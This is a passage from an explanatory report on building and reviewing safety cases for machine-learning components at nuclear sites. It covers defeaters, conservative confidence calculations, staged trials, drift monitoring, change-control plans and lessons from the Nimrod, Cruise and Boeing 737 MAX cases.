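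They also concluded that SACE cannot be applied after a system has been built or its hardware chosen, because the analysis is meant to shape the design. Projects at nuclear sites often start with existing equipment, as this one did. A licensee that buys a finished robot and then commissions a safety case may find that the changes the safety case requires are no longer practical.

SACE gave the engineers no specific guidance on how to validate the results of each stage. They relied on review by colleagues to judge whether they had considered enough environmental conditions. That judgement was probably easier for a sealed box, with its controlled lighting and pressure, than it would be for a robot that moves around a site.

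From the analysis, the engineers found that in many cases a fixed, pre-programmed action could easily replace the autonomous decision. This would remove a learned component from the safety case, so they would not need evidence to support it. Two of the paper's six authors came from the York programme behind SACE, which gives the paper's criticisms of the method some extra weight. But the team had not reached the later stages, so it could not show that SACE leads to a complete case that a regulator would accept.

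### The BIG argument and general-purpose AI

Habli and colleagues combine these methods in their BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. An AMLAS argument about the model supports a SACE argument about the system, which in turn supports an ethical argument about who benefits, who bears the risk and whether the balance is fair. One of their examples, a satellite that detects wildfires, shows why the model and the system need separate arguments. The system must report a fire within three hours of its start, but even a perfect model cannot detect a fire before the satellite passes over it.

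Developers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models, have also taken up safety cases. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four lines of argument: the AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe. According to Habli and colleagues, this work mostly considers a model's dangerous capabilities apart from any particular use, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The evidence comes from capability tests, audits and attempts to defeat the safeguards. The safety claim is much wider than one about weld films, because the developer cannot list the model's users, tasks or surroundings in advance. Testers may fail to get dangerous help from the model, but the safety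 case has to cover everyone else who might try. A plant that wanted to use the model would need more than this safety case, because it would not cover the plant's hazards.

### Looking for defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the American research institute SRI International proposed a stricter way of writing safety cases. Writers build the argument from a few standard steps, such as the mock case's split between present and future performance, and explain why each step is valid. They also separate measurements from conclusions. If they measured that the system found 190 of 200 defects, they need further support to conclude that it finds at least 90% of the plant's defects.

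In this approach, good evidence must help distinguish the claim from its opposite. A system that finds 95% of defects has about a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, while one that finds 80% has only about a 0.15% chance, so the result is about 150 times as likely from the better system. Finding ten out of ten is less than six times as likely from the better system. A certificate that the developers followed their own procedures might be almost as easy to obtain for a poor model as for a good one, in which case it does very little to support the claim.

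The writers must also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They record each defeater beside the part of the argument it would undermine. They can then refute it with evidence, change the system or the claim, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why it is too small to affect the decision.

Suppose the weld system finds 190 of 200 actionable defects in its final test, which is enough to support a claim of 90% detection at 95% confidence. Three qualified radiographers agreed on the label for every film. A reviewer raises the defeater that some serious defects are too faint for radiographers to see on film, so the test never counted them.

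The team responds to the reviewer by examining the same welds with ultrasound, which can detect some cracks that barely show on a radiograph. More tests on films labelled in the same way would not resolve the objection. If ultrasound reveals 20 more actionable defects, and the system had flagged only four of them, the system's score falls to 194 out of 220, or 88%, and the test no longer supports the claim.

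The developers may reply with their own defeater, that the ultrasound reported defects that don't exist. The team can check by cutting open the 20 welds. If ten are sound, including two that the system had flagged, the score becomes 192 out of 210, or 91%, which is too close to 90% to support the claim at 95% confidence. The original claim would hold only if nearly all the extra defects were false alarms.

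If the defects are real, the licensee could limit its claim to defects that qualified radiographers can see on film. This narrower claim might be well supported, but the plant would need another way to deal with the faint cracks, such as regular ultrasonic inspection of the most important welds. Finding the defeater would have been useful even though it did not show that the AI was worse than a human reader.

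Bloomfield and Rushby want the search to continue until no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Nobody can know that they have thought of everything, and a team may be tempted to list weak defeaters it can easily dismiss. It makes sense to give the task to people who gain nothing from the system's approval, although they can still overlook faults.

### The arithmetic of doubt

A small remaining doubt can have a large effect on a reliability claim. Suppose that experts are 99% confident that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, but know nothing about how badly it might perform if they are wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment*, analysed what such a judgement supports. In the worst case, the system fails exactly once in 10,000 demands if the experts are right and every time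 if they are wrong. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then:

*(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 1) = 0.0101, or about 1 in 100.*

Almost all of this figure comes from the 1% doubt. More generally, if the claimed failure probability is *p* and the doubt is *d*, the worst case is *p + d − pd*, which can never be less than *d*. A more ambitious claim therefore doesn't help unless the experts are also more confident:

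| Claimed failure probability | Confidence in the claim | Failure probability it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.991% | about 1 in 10,000 |

It is hard to imagine justifying 99.991% confidence in a judgement about a learned component. But the worst case, in which the system fails every time, is often too pessimistic, because testing would soon expose such a system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives formal support to the common practice of making a strong claim with high confidence and then relying only on a weaker one.

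Suppose that the same experts, still 99% confident in 1 in 10,000, then watch the system handle some representative demands without a failure. The worst case consistent with their opinion and the tests improves quickly:

| Demands without a failure | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | about 1 in 7,300 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 9,600 |

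These numbers of tests are tiny compared with the tens of thousands needed to support the claim by testing alone. So few are enough mainly because of the experts' prior confidence, which leaves the tests only to rule out the possibility that the system is very bad. The result is no better than the reasons for that confidence. An expert who was 99% confident merely because the developers seemed competent would get the same figures.

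The calculation also assumes that the tests could reveal the problem. If the 1% doubt is that the test demands don't resemble real ones, or that the labels are wrong, the system could pass 1,000 tests and the doubt would remain at 1%, leaving the supported figure near 1 in 100. This is often true of a learned component, because doubts about the data affect both the model and its tests. Searching for defeaters is valuable here because it directs effort at doubts that more testing of the same kind cannot reduce.

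The same reasoning can inform decisions about early use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini showed how an initial period of safe driving can, under certain conditions, justify more confidence that a driverless car will be safe in its next period of use.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the basic task of a safety case, which is to argue that a system is safe. Confirmation bias tends to make people with this task look for evidence that the system is safe and discount evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, since hazard analysis is most useful when it finds something wrong.

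Searching for defeaters and starting from hazardous decisions, as SACE does, both respond directly to Leveson's criticism by giving engineers a reason to look for problems. But they don't remove the incentive to reach a favourable conclusion, especially if the supplier has already spent its budget and promised a delivery date. Her criticism is also a good reason to start the safety case early, when a serious objection can still change the design.

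The loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006 showed how badly a safety case can fail. The aircraft caught fire soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors. Those who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. When the contractor presented the task as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% were "unclassified".

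Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. A licensee could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake with AI. If a weld system has run for five years without a known accident, its owner may treat that record as proof of safety, although missed cracks can stay hidden for longer. A set of 34 AMLAS documents would not help if everyone involved had already decided that the system was safe.

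### Confidence scores

Some researchers have tried to calculate overall confidence in a safety argument from its individual parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible result, not with an experiment or a study of past systems. They also showed that the methods could produce implausible results, and concluded that they needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

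An average confidence score can hide a serious fault. Suppose an argument needs all 20 of its supporting claims to be true, and assessors are 99% confident in each. If they then discover that one claim is false, the average falls only to 94%, although the argument no longer holds. Multiplying the scores would correctly give zero. But multiplication would give only 82% even before the discovery, and it assumes that the doubts about the claims are independent, which is wrong if the same mistake in the training data affects several of them.

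The worst-case calculation by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright is less vulnerable to this criticism, because its assumptions are explicit and it doesn't assume any particular relationship between the doubts. Someone still has to supply the 99%, though, usually by judgement. The calculation seems more useful for showing how damaging a doubt could be than for proving that a system is good enough.

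### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Little evidence shows that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the approach, acknowledge that critics have noted this and that industries adopt safety cases mainly because they seem sensible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other published criticisms, including poor guidance on how to write a convincing argument and dependence on a good regulatory culture.

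The effect of safety cases is hard to measure, partly because industries have often adopted them after major accidents. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Major accidents usually also bring new equipment, stricter inspection and greater caution, so a later fall in accidents would not show which change had worked. Serious accidents are also too rare in most of these industries for a simple before-and-after comparison. American airlines became extremely safe under mostly prescriptive rules, which suggests that safety cases are not the only way to get good results.

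The glovebox project offers modest evidence in favour. Mulvana and colleagues report that checking a detailed description of the operating conditions led them to consider failures outside the autonomous system that nobody had raised before. A safety case should bring this kind of benefit, but the engineers had chosen the method themselves, and no second team analysed the same glovebox without it.

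## Running staged trials and keeping the evidence valid after changes

A safety case written before a system enters service relies on a prediction of how the system will perform. The duty holder can test that prediction gradually by giving the system little authority at first and more as evidence accumulates.

In a staged trial, a real system handles real inputs while people record what it gets right and wrong, whereas a regulatory sandbox only examines a proposal. According to ONR, its 2025–26 sandbox raised no fundamental concerns that could prevent initial trials of the weld and waste systems.

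A trial on a working plant needs its own safety case. ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a time, but expects the duty holder to keep the risk tolerable and ALARP throughout. It suggests extra protection during commissioning and early operation, some of which the duty holder may later remove. Designers have to plan for the extra protection. For example, a waste-sorting line could send every item past the gamma detector at first, but only if the detector is fast enough.

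### Four stages for the weld system

Participants in ONR and the Environment Agency's pilot sandbox proposed using AI first as an adviser and later as a supervisor, after gaining experience on systems with no safety significance. Neither ONR nor Adelard sets numerical conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so a duty holder must propose its own. A plan for the weld system might look like this (the conditions are illustrative):

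| Stage | What the AI may do | Data collected | Advance if | Hold if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen running | Read every film, but nobody sees its answers until the radiographer has recorded a decision | Both answers for every film, and the true state of the weld where they differ | It misses no more than 3 of the first 76 actionable defects | Too few defects of an important type have turned up | It misses more than 3 |
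| Advice | Comment on a film after the radiographer has read it | Each answer the radiographer changes, and whether the change was right | Radiographers find more defects with the AI, and catch the AI mistakes that testers insert | Radiographers start accepting comments without checking them | Radiographers do worse with the AI than without it |
| Supervised action | Sort the films, but a radiographer confirms each clearance | Each clearance the radiographer overrules, and the time spent on each film | Wrong clearances stay below a set limit for a year | The plant changes its scanner or type of weld | An actionable defect gets past both the AI and the radiographer |
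| Limited control | Clear films alone, for named welds whose failure the plant can tolerate | Results from a sample of cleared films and from later ultrasonic inspections | Another type of weld has passed the earlier stages | A drift alarm sounds | The sample shows too many misses |

The duty holder should set these conditions before the trial starts, because a team that has seen good results may be tempted to relax them.

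Unseen running is the safest stage but could take the longest. To find 76 actionable defects, the plant needs about 7,600 films if 1% of them show one, and about 76,000 if 0.1% do. The plant could shorten the stage by adding films of known defects from elsewhere, but would then have to show that those films resemble its own.

This stage also produces the best evidence, because the AI's answers don't affect what happens next. The radiographer reads every film independently, which reveals most of the AI's misses. Defects that both miss remain hidden unless someone checks a sample of the welds by another method, such as ultrasound. Under limited control, nobody reads most of the films the AI clears, so its misses are much harder to find.

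Driverless cars have the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the result depends on their model of the traffic.

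Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that count failures without recording their type. In one example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. Such a log would show only four failures. They found that this kind of data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use it cautiously. The weld trial should therefore record missed defects and false alarms separately, along with the software version, scanner and type of weld.

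### Adelard's order of deployment

Adelard takes a similarly gradual approach to the industry as a whole. Its March 2026 route map arranges AI systems in the order in which the industry should deploy them:

| Order | Type of system | Examples | What the duty holder must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance, drawing attention to alarms, chat assistants for designers | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
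| 2 | Safety-related, but the rest of the system can contain a failure | Limited control behind hard limits; automatic shutdown with a conventional backup | Guards and monitors will successfully intervene |
| 3 | Some safety risk, and failures are hard to contain | An autonomous system with a safe state and a simpler model that can veto its decisions | The consequences are low enough to tolerate |
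| 4 | Safety-critical, under tight constraints | None given | The AI reduces more risk than it adds, and its use is ALARP |

Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods for systems with up to limited control before tackling full autonomy. It allows one to five years for the first systems and three to ten for more complex ones, but expects the pace to depend on demand and research progress. It wants research on all four types to proceed at the same time.

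The order limits the harm from early mistakes, but experience with one type may not transfer well to the next. A company that runs a maintenance predictor for five years learns how to manage data, suppliers and software updates, but learns little about whether a different model would shut down a reactor system correctly. ONR similarly says that lessons may transfer less well when the new use depends more heavily on AI.

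### How much confidence a run without failures adds

An assessor usually has some reason to trust a system before a trial begins, such as good test results. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with new evidence. Its usual form requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

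Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this method to the growth of a fleet of driverless cars. In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability *P* that the system never fails. If it does have a flaw, it fails on each demand with an unknown probability *q*. After *n* demands without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* demands is:

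*(1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ[1 − (1 − q)ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].*

The analyst then finds the value of *q* that maximizes this chance. The worst case lies between the extremes, because a very bad system would probably have failed already and a very good one would probably survive the next period too.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the system never fails, and it then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. The worst value of *q* for the next 1,000 demands is about 1 in 1,390. Among 1,000 systems that fit the assessor's belief, 900 never fail and 100 have the flaw. About 49 of the flawed systems survive the first 1,000 demands, which leaves 949 systems. About 25 of them fail during the next 1,000, so the worst-case chance of failure is 25 in 949, or about 2.6%, down from 10% before the run.

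An assessor who was only 50% sure gets a much weaker result from the same run:

| Worst-case chance of a failure in | 90% sure beforehand | 50% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The next 200 demands | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| The next 1,000 demands | 2.6% | 17.2% |
| The next 5,000 demands | 6.0% | 34.8% |

These percentages depend only on the ratio of future to past demands, so they also apply to the next 10,000 demands after 10,000 without a failure.

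Bishop and colleagues call the gradual process "bootstrapping". Limited confidence justifies a short period of operation, and success in that period justifies more. If a regulator allows each stage a 5% chance of failure, an assessor who was 90% sure can make the next stage three times as long as all the earlier operation combined, so the total grows from 1,000 demands to 16,000 in two stages. An assessor who was 50% sure can add only a fifth each time and needs 16 stages to reach the same total. The 5% limit applies to each stage separately, so the chance of a failure during the whole programme can be higher.

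Running more systems at once uses up this allowance faster. With 92% prior confidence, the next stage can be five times as long as the past record, so a system that has run safely at one plant for two months could run for another ten. If the licensee installed it at five similar plants, the plants would use up those ten plant-months in two calendar months.

A single failure ends the calculation, because it proves the system is not perfect. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early in a trial, when a serious mishap should be very unlikely. They acknowledge that the method doesn't suit a large, mature fleet, which will have occasional accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

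### Why "never fails" is implausible for a learned component

Bishop and colleagues think a very simple safety device, such as a monitor that brakes when it detects a fixed obstacle, might plausibly have no dangerous design faults. They do not expect the same of a car's main control functions, which are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. Developers of a learned component usually know from their own tests that it makes mistakes.

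The weaker assumption is that the system probably fails no more often than some very low rate. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks (2020)* includes a bound of this kind among the possible starting beliefs for a system with a neural network. In its framework, the operator may relax restrictions on the system's use as confidence grows.

The change makes little difference if the claimed failure rate is low enough. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the system fails no more than once in a million demands, rather than 90% sure that it never fails. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is then 2.7% instead of 2.6%. But if the assessor is 90% sure only that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, the worst-case chance is about 12%, mostly because a system with that failure rate has a 9.5% chance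 of failing in any 1,000 demands.

More operation alone cannot remove this remaining risk from the calculation. If the starting belief is a limit of 1 in 1,000, the worst-case rate will never fall below that, even after a billion demands without a failure. The duty holder needs other evidence, such as further simulation or formal verification, to justify a lower limit.

Neither assumption fits the weld model by itself, because the model may miss one defect in ten. The calculation could still apply to the whole inspection process if a mishap is defined as a dangerous crack getting past every check and entering service. But such a crack might stay hidden for years, so a short run without a known mishap would be very weak evidence of safety.

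The prior confidence also needs evidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used the conservative method to combine road testing with evidence from design and verification. Bishop and colleagues report that, for a target of about one death per 100 million miles, this could reduce the death-free driving needed from 275 million miles to 69 million. But the assessor must already be 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than that target, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence before the cars had driven much.

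A second line of defence can provide more useful prior evidence. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10 million, with a 10% doubt that the true figure is 1 in 100. The doubt again accounts for almost all of the combined probability, which is about 1 in 1,000. He suggests looking for a "backup claim" that holds even if the main one is wrong. If a guard supports a backup claim of 1 in 10,000, the combined probability falls to about 1 in 100,000.

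### California's permits and the Cruise suspension

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors, went through these stages in San Francisco. Its 2021 permit for public use allowed it to operate only in part of the city, at night, at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV then had the company halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night, which was a hold in the weld plan's terms.

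The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It had learned about the dragging from another government agency. It still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

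The stages probably limited the harm, because the fleet was still small and the DMV could withdraw permission within a day. But they didn't reveal the fault before someone was hurt. The car had to detect a person trapped underneath it, a situation that almost never arises in ordinary driving. A hazard that occurs on average once in 10 million miles has only about a 39% chance of appearing in the first 5 million.

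The state has since changed its approach. From July 2026, a 2024 law allows police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In April 2025 the DMV proposed minimum test mileages for each stage, fuller reporting, and powers to restrict a fleet's size, area or speed without suspending the whole permit. Such intermediate powers make it easier for a regulator to act on weak warning signs. They still depend on honest reports from the company, so a trial plan should state who receives the raw data and how soon.

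### Risk to the public and rare emergencies

Trials can expose people to a system that nobody has shown to be safe, and the pedestrians in San Francisco hadn't agreed to take part in one. Regulators can use Bishop and colleagues' calculation to estimate the risk, but not to decide whether it is fair. A 5% chance of a mishap might be acceptable if the worst result is an unnecessary repair to a sound weld, but it would be intolerable if the worst result were a release of radioactivity.

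Refusing every trial also prolongs the danger to people who currently do the work in hazardous conditions. Nuclear operators have an advantage because they can often run the AI unseen or test it on harmless dummy items. For later stages, ONR supports learning from trials and early operation if robust controls ensure that the system can "fail safely". A duty holder that cannot provide these controls has no good case for starting the trial.

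The harder objection is that easy early stages provide little evidence about emergencies. Suppose a system handles 3,000 demands without a failure, but only 30 of them are emergencies. The zero-failure rule supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for that mixture of demands, but about 1 in 10 for emergencies alone.

*CUBICS (2026)* presents a method that estimates the probability of failure separately for each situation and updates it as evidence arrives, so that many easy successes don't hide a lack of evidence about difficult cases. The method cannot supply that missing evidence, so the duty holder has to stage emergencies or keep the AI out of them. For a glovebox robot, testers could drop tools, switch off lights and jam a gripper. They would still miss emergencies nobody had thought of, and for those the plant needs a guard that works whatever the AI does.

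### What resets the evidence

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict winter performance. Several kinds of change can weaken or invalidate the evidence from a trial.

Retraining affects the earlier evidence most, because it produces a new component. Bishop and colleagues say the old record can still count if the duty holder convincingly shows that the change has not made the system less safe. Salako and Muhammad cite newer work that extends this reasoning. The condition is hard to meet for a learned component, because attempts to repair it may make its reliability fluctuate without clearly improving.

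A practical approach is to run the new version with its results hidden while the old version's results are still used for decisions. If the two disagree on 60 of 10,000 films, experts can examine those 60 to see which version is right. This comparison takes little expert time, but it does not reveal defects that both versions miss, so the new version still needs a test on fresh defects.

A new site may have different scanners, alloys and working habits. ONR expects a duty holder to reassess the safety case and revalidate the system before putting it to a new use, although general lessons from the first use may speed up the work. A second plant could reuse the training course and the design of the guards, but it should start the trials again by running the system with its output hidden from staff.

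Sensors and inputs can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A scanner's detector may slowly lose sensitivity, or a new welding method may produce finer cracks. The evidence about the model then no longer applies to the inputs it receives, even though the model itself has not changed.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. The easiest sign to watch is how often the AI flags a film, but this can miss the most dangerous kind of drift, a fall in the detection rate. Suppose the weld system normally flags 585 of every 10,000 films, 90 with real defects and 495 false alarms. If its detection rate falls from 90% to 70% and false alarms stay the same, it flags 565. At 200 films a week, the average drops from 11.7 flags to 11.3, too small a change to notice among the normal variation.

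A set of reference welds with known defects gives a much clearer signal. Suppose technicians scan 60 of them every month, and the AI finds 54 in January. Because the model is frozen, it should find nearly the same 54 each time. If it finds only 47 in June, the scanner or the way people use it has probably changed. But the reference welds cannot reveal a new type of crack, so the plant also needs to measure its incoming films and inspect some cleared welds by another method.

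Monitoring can also cover later outcomes. Participants in the pilot sandbox suggested watching for more radioactive waste than expected, which might show that a robot was working badly. They also wanted monitors to be able to put the AI into a safe or slow mode when it left its permitted limits. If an alarm were only recorded in a monthly report, the system would keep running in the meantime.

### Revalidation and change plans agreed in advance

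ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and recommends a proportionate assessment of each change's effects. This is compatible with Adelard's view that any change to the model requires a full new test, because many changes leave the model alone. A scheme for the weld system might be:

| Change | Evidence that remains useful | New work |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the results screen | Tests of the model | Check that radiographers read the results correctly |
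| Replacement scanner of the same type | Most tests of the model | Scan the reference welds and compare the answers |
| New alloy or type of weld | The development records and procedures | Test on new defects and return to unseen running for those welds |
| Retrained model | Tests of the guards and staff training | Repeat the full test on fresh defects and return to unseen running |

The scheme works only if the duty holder knows about every change. ONR therefore wants supplier contracts to provide for secure and traceable updates. A supplier that improved its image-processing software without telling the duty holder could invalidate the plant's tests, even if the model stayed the same.

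The US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), allows manufacturers to agree some changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with its original application. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
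- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls them

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device passes the agreed tests. For example, a company might use a plan to retrain software that reads medical scans so that it works with more models of scanner. A change outside the plan, such as using the software for a different disease, would normally need a new application.

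The approach encourages manufacturers to correct known weaknesses promptly and to set the pass mark before they see the results. But the FDA approves the update method before the updated model exists, so much depends on the tests. The protocol should therefore require fresh test data for each version.

A British licensee could adapt the idea under Licence Condition 22, which covers modifications and experiments on existing plant and already requires the licensee to classify them by safety significance. A plan for the weld system could allow retraining for one new scanner, provided the retrained model missed no more than three of 76 fresh defects and ran for a month with its output unseen. The plan would also need to limit cumulative change, because ten small updates might each pass their test and still leave the plant with a model very different from the one its safety case describes.

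## Reaching a decision when the evidence is incomplete

A panel reviewing a learned component will rarely have all the evidence it wants. Some gaps come from the technology, because nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour to a design. Others come from how companies buy, sell and review the product. In those cases the evidence may exist, or somebody could produce it at reasonable cost, but the panel never receives it.

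Suppose a licensee has bought the weld system from a supplier and asks a panel to confirm that it finds at least 90% of serious defects. The panel receives a long safety case and a summary of the supplier's tests.

### Why the evidence may not reach the panel

The supplier may refuse to share its training scans because they belong to other customers, or its model details because a competitor could copy them. ONR warns that intellectual property disputes may arise when licensees ask vendors to show that their AI components meet requirements. Licensees have little bargaining power once they have paid for a system, and ONR advises them to deal with the matter early.

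Full disclosure isn't always necessary. An independent assessor could examine the scans at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they cover the types of weld in the plant. The licensee could also test the system on its own welds without seeing how it works. If the supplier refuses both, the panel should treat the supplier's figures as unsupported, even if the refusal makes commercial sense.

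Too few people understand both AI and nuclear plants, which also makes decisions harder. ONR says the knowledge a licensee needs to act as an intelligent customer for AI is "currently limited within the nuclear sector", and that regulators need the same mixture of knowledge. An AI specialist might be satisfied that the system finds 95% of defects, without knowing that the 5% it misses are places where the metal has not fused, which are often more dangerous than pores. A radiographer would see the danger but might not notice that the developers had tuned the model on the test scans.

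The licensee may also be unable to judge what it has bought. The panel can find out by questioning the licensee's own staff without the supplier in the room. Adelard lists what a safety justification has to establish about an AI component, and the list makes a good set of questions:

- What should the component do?
- On which inputs should it work correctly?
- How will it behave on other inputs?
- What are all its possible outputs?
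- How might its behaviour change over time?

If only the supplier can answer, the licensee isn't ready to rely on the system, however good the product is.

Finally, the panel sees only what the developer chooses to submit. Suppose the developer has tested the system at five plants, where it found 96%, 94%, 93%, 84% and 78% of defects. If the submission covers only the first three plants, it reports an average of 94%, but the average for all five is 89%. Every number in the submission would be true, and the panel could not learn about the other two plants by reading it.

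### What the Boeing 737 MAX reviewers found

One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. MCAS had no learned component, so the difficulties of machine learning cannot explain why the regulator failed to recognise the danger.

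The FAA, the US aviation regulator, asked a team drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019. It found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread information about MCAS across many documents, which went to separate groups of reviewers. Boeing had also extended MCAS during development so that it worked at lower speeds and could move the tail surface about four times as far. The team concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

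The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500. The team also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who acted for the FAA.

In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had withheld important evidence from the FAA. The certification assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated wrongly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

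When a nuclear panel knows only what a supplier tells it about a model, it should ask for a single description of everything the AI can do, a list of changes since the first hazard analysis, and the unfavourable test results. The licensee should confirm in writing that the list of results is complete. This makes an omission harder to excuse as a choice about presentation, although it doesn't prevent concealment.

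### What to ask for, and in what order

It makes sense to begin with questions that are cheap to answer and could end or shorten the review. One possible order is:

| Request | Answer that reveals a weak submission |
|---|---|
| 1. What happens if the AI is wrong, and who would notice | "It is 98% accurate." |
| 2. How well the present method works, and why a conventional device would not do | "People make mistakes." |
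| 3. The exact claim and its operating limits | "It works on all standard welds." |
| 4. A list of every test of every version, with the results | Results for the final version only |
| 5. Where the data came from, who labelled it and who held the test set | "The data is representative." |
| 6. The cases that the system got wrong | "Those were outliers." |
| 7. A test on welds that an independent team chooses | "That would reveal confidential information." |
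| 8. What would make the licensee withdraw the system | "The supplier will send an update." |

If a wrong answer could do no harm, the panel may need little beyond the first two requests. The response to the second can also end the review early. ONR and the Environment Agency put a comparison with traditional technology first among the key findings of their pilot. Adelard thinks a licensee would struggle to show that AI reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable if a conventional system could do the job adequately and reliably.

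The sixth request is often more useful to a panel than the overall score. If the system missed ten of 200 defects, a radiographer can look at all ten films in an hour. Eight of them might come from the same scanner, and the panel can then ask about that scanner. A developer who has never looked at the missed films has probably not tried hard to find out where the system fails.

An independent test comes late because it is expensive and the panel needs the earlier answers to design it. If the supplier refuses to allow the test, that is more serious than refusing to publish the model's design, since the supplier can let outsiders test a system without telling them how it works.

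### How reliably reviewers find flaws

A panel can have all the documents and still miss a fault in them. A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) cites earlier work that describes challenging safety arguments by hand as slow and prone to error. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, which drew partly on faulty reasoning they had found in real safety cases. Many people had presumably read those cases, but a panel can't work out from a list of fallacies what proportion its own members are likely to miss, and there is little experimental evidence on that question.

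A panel can estimate how many flaws it has missed with a method that software engineers have used for code inspections. Two reviewers read the same safety case without conferring. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and four flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer has then found a third of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer also found a third of all the flaws, the total is about 30. Together the two have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain.

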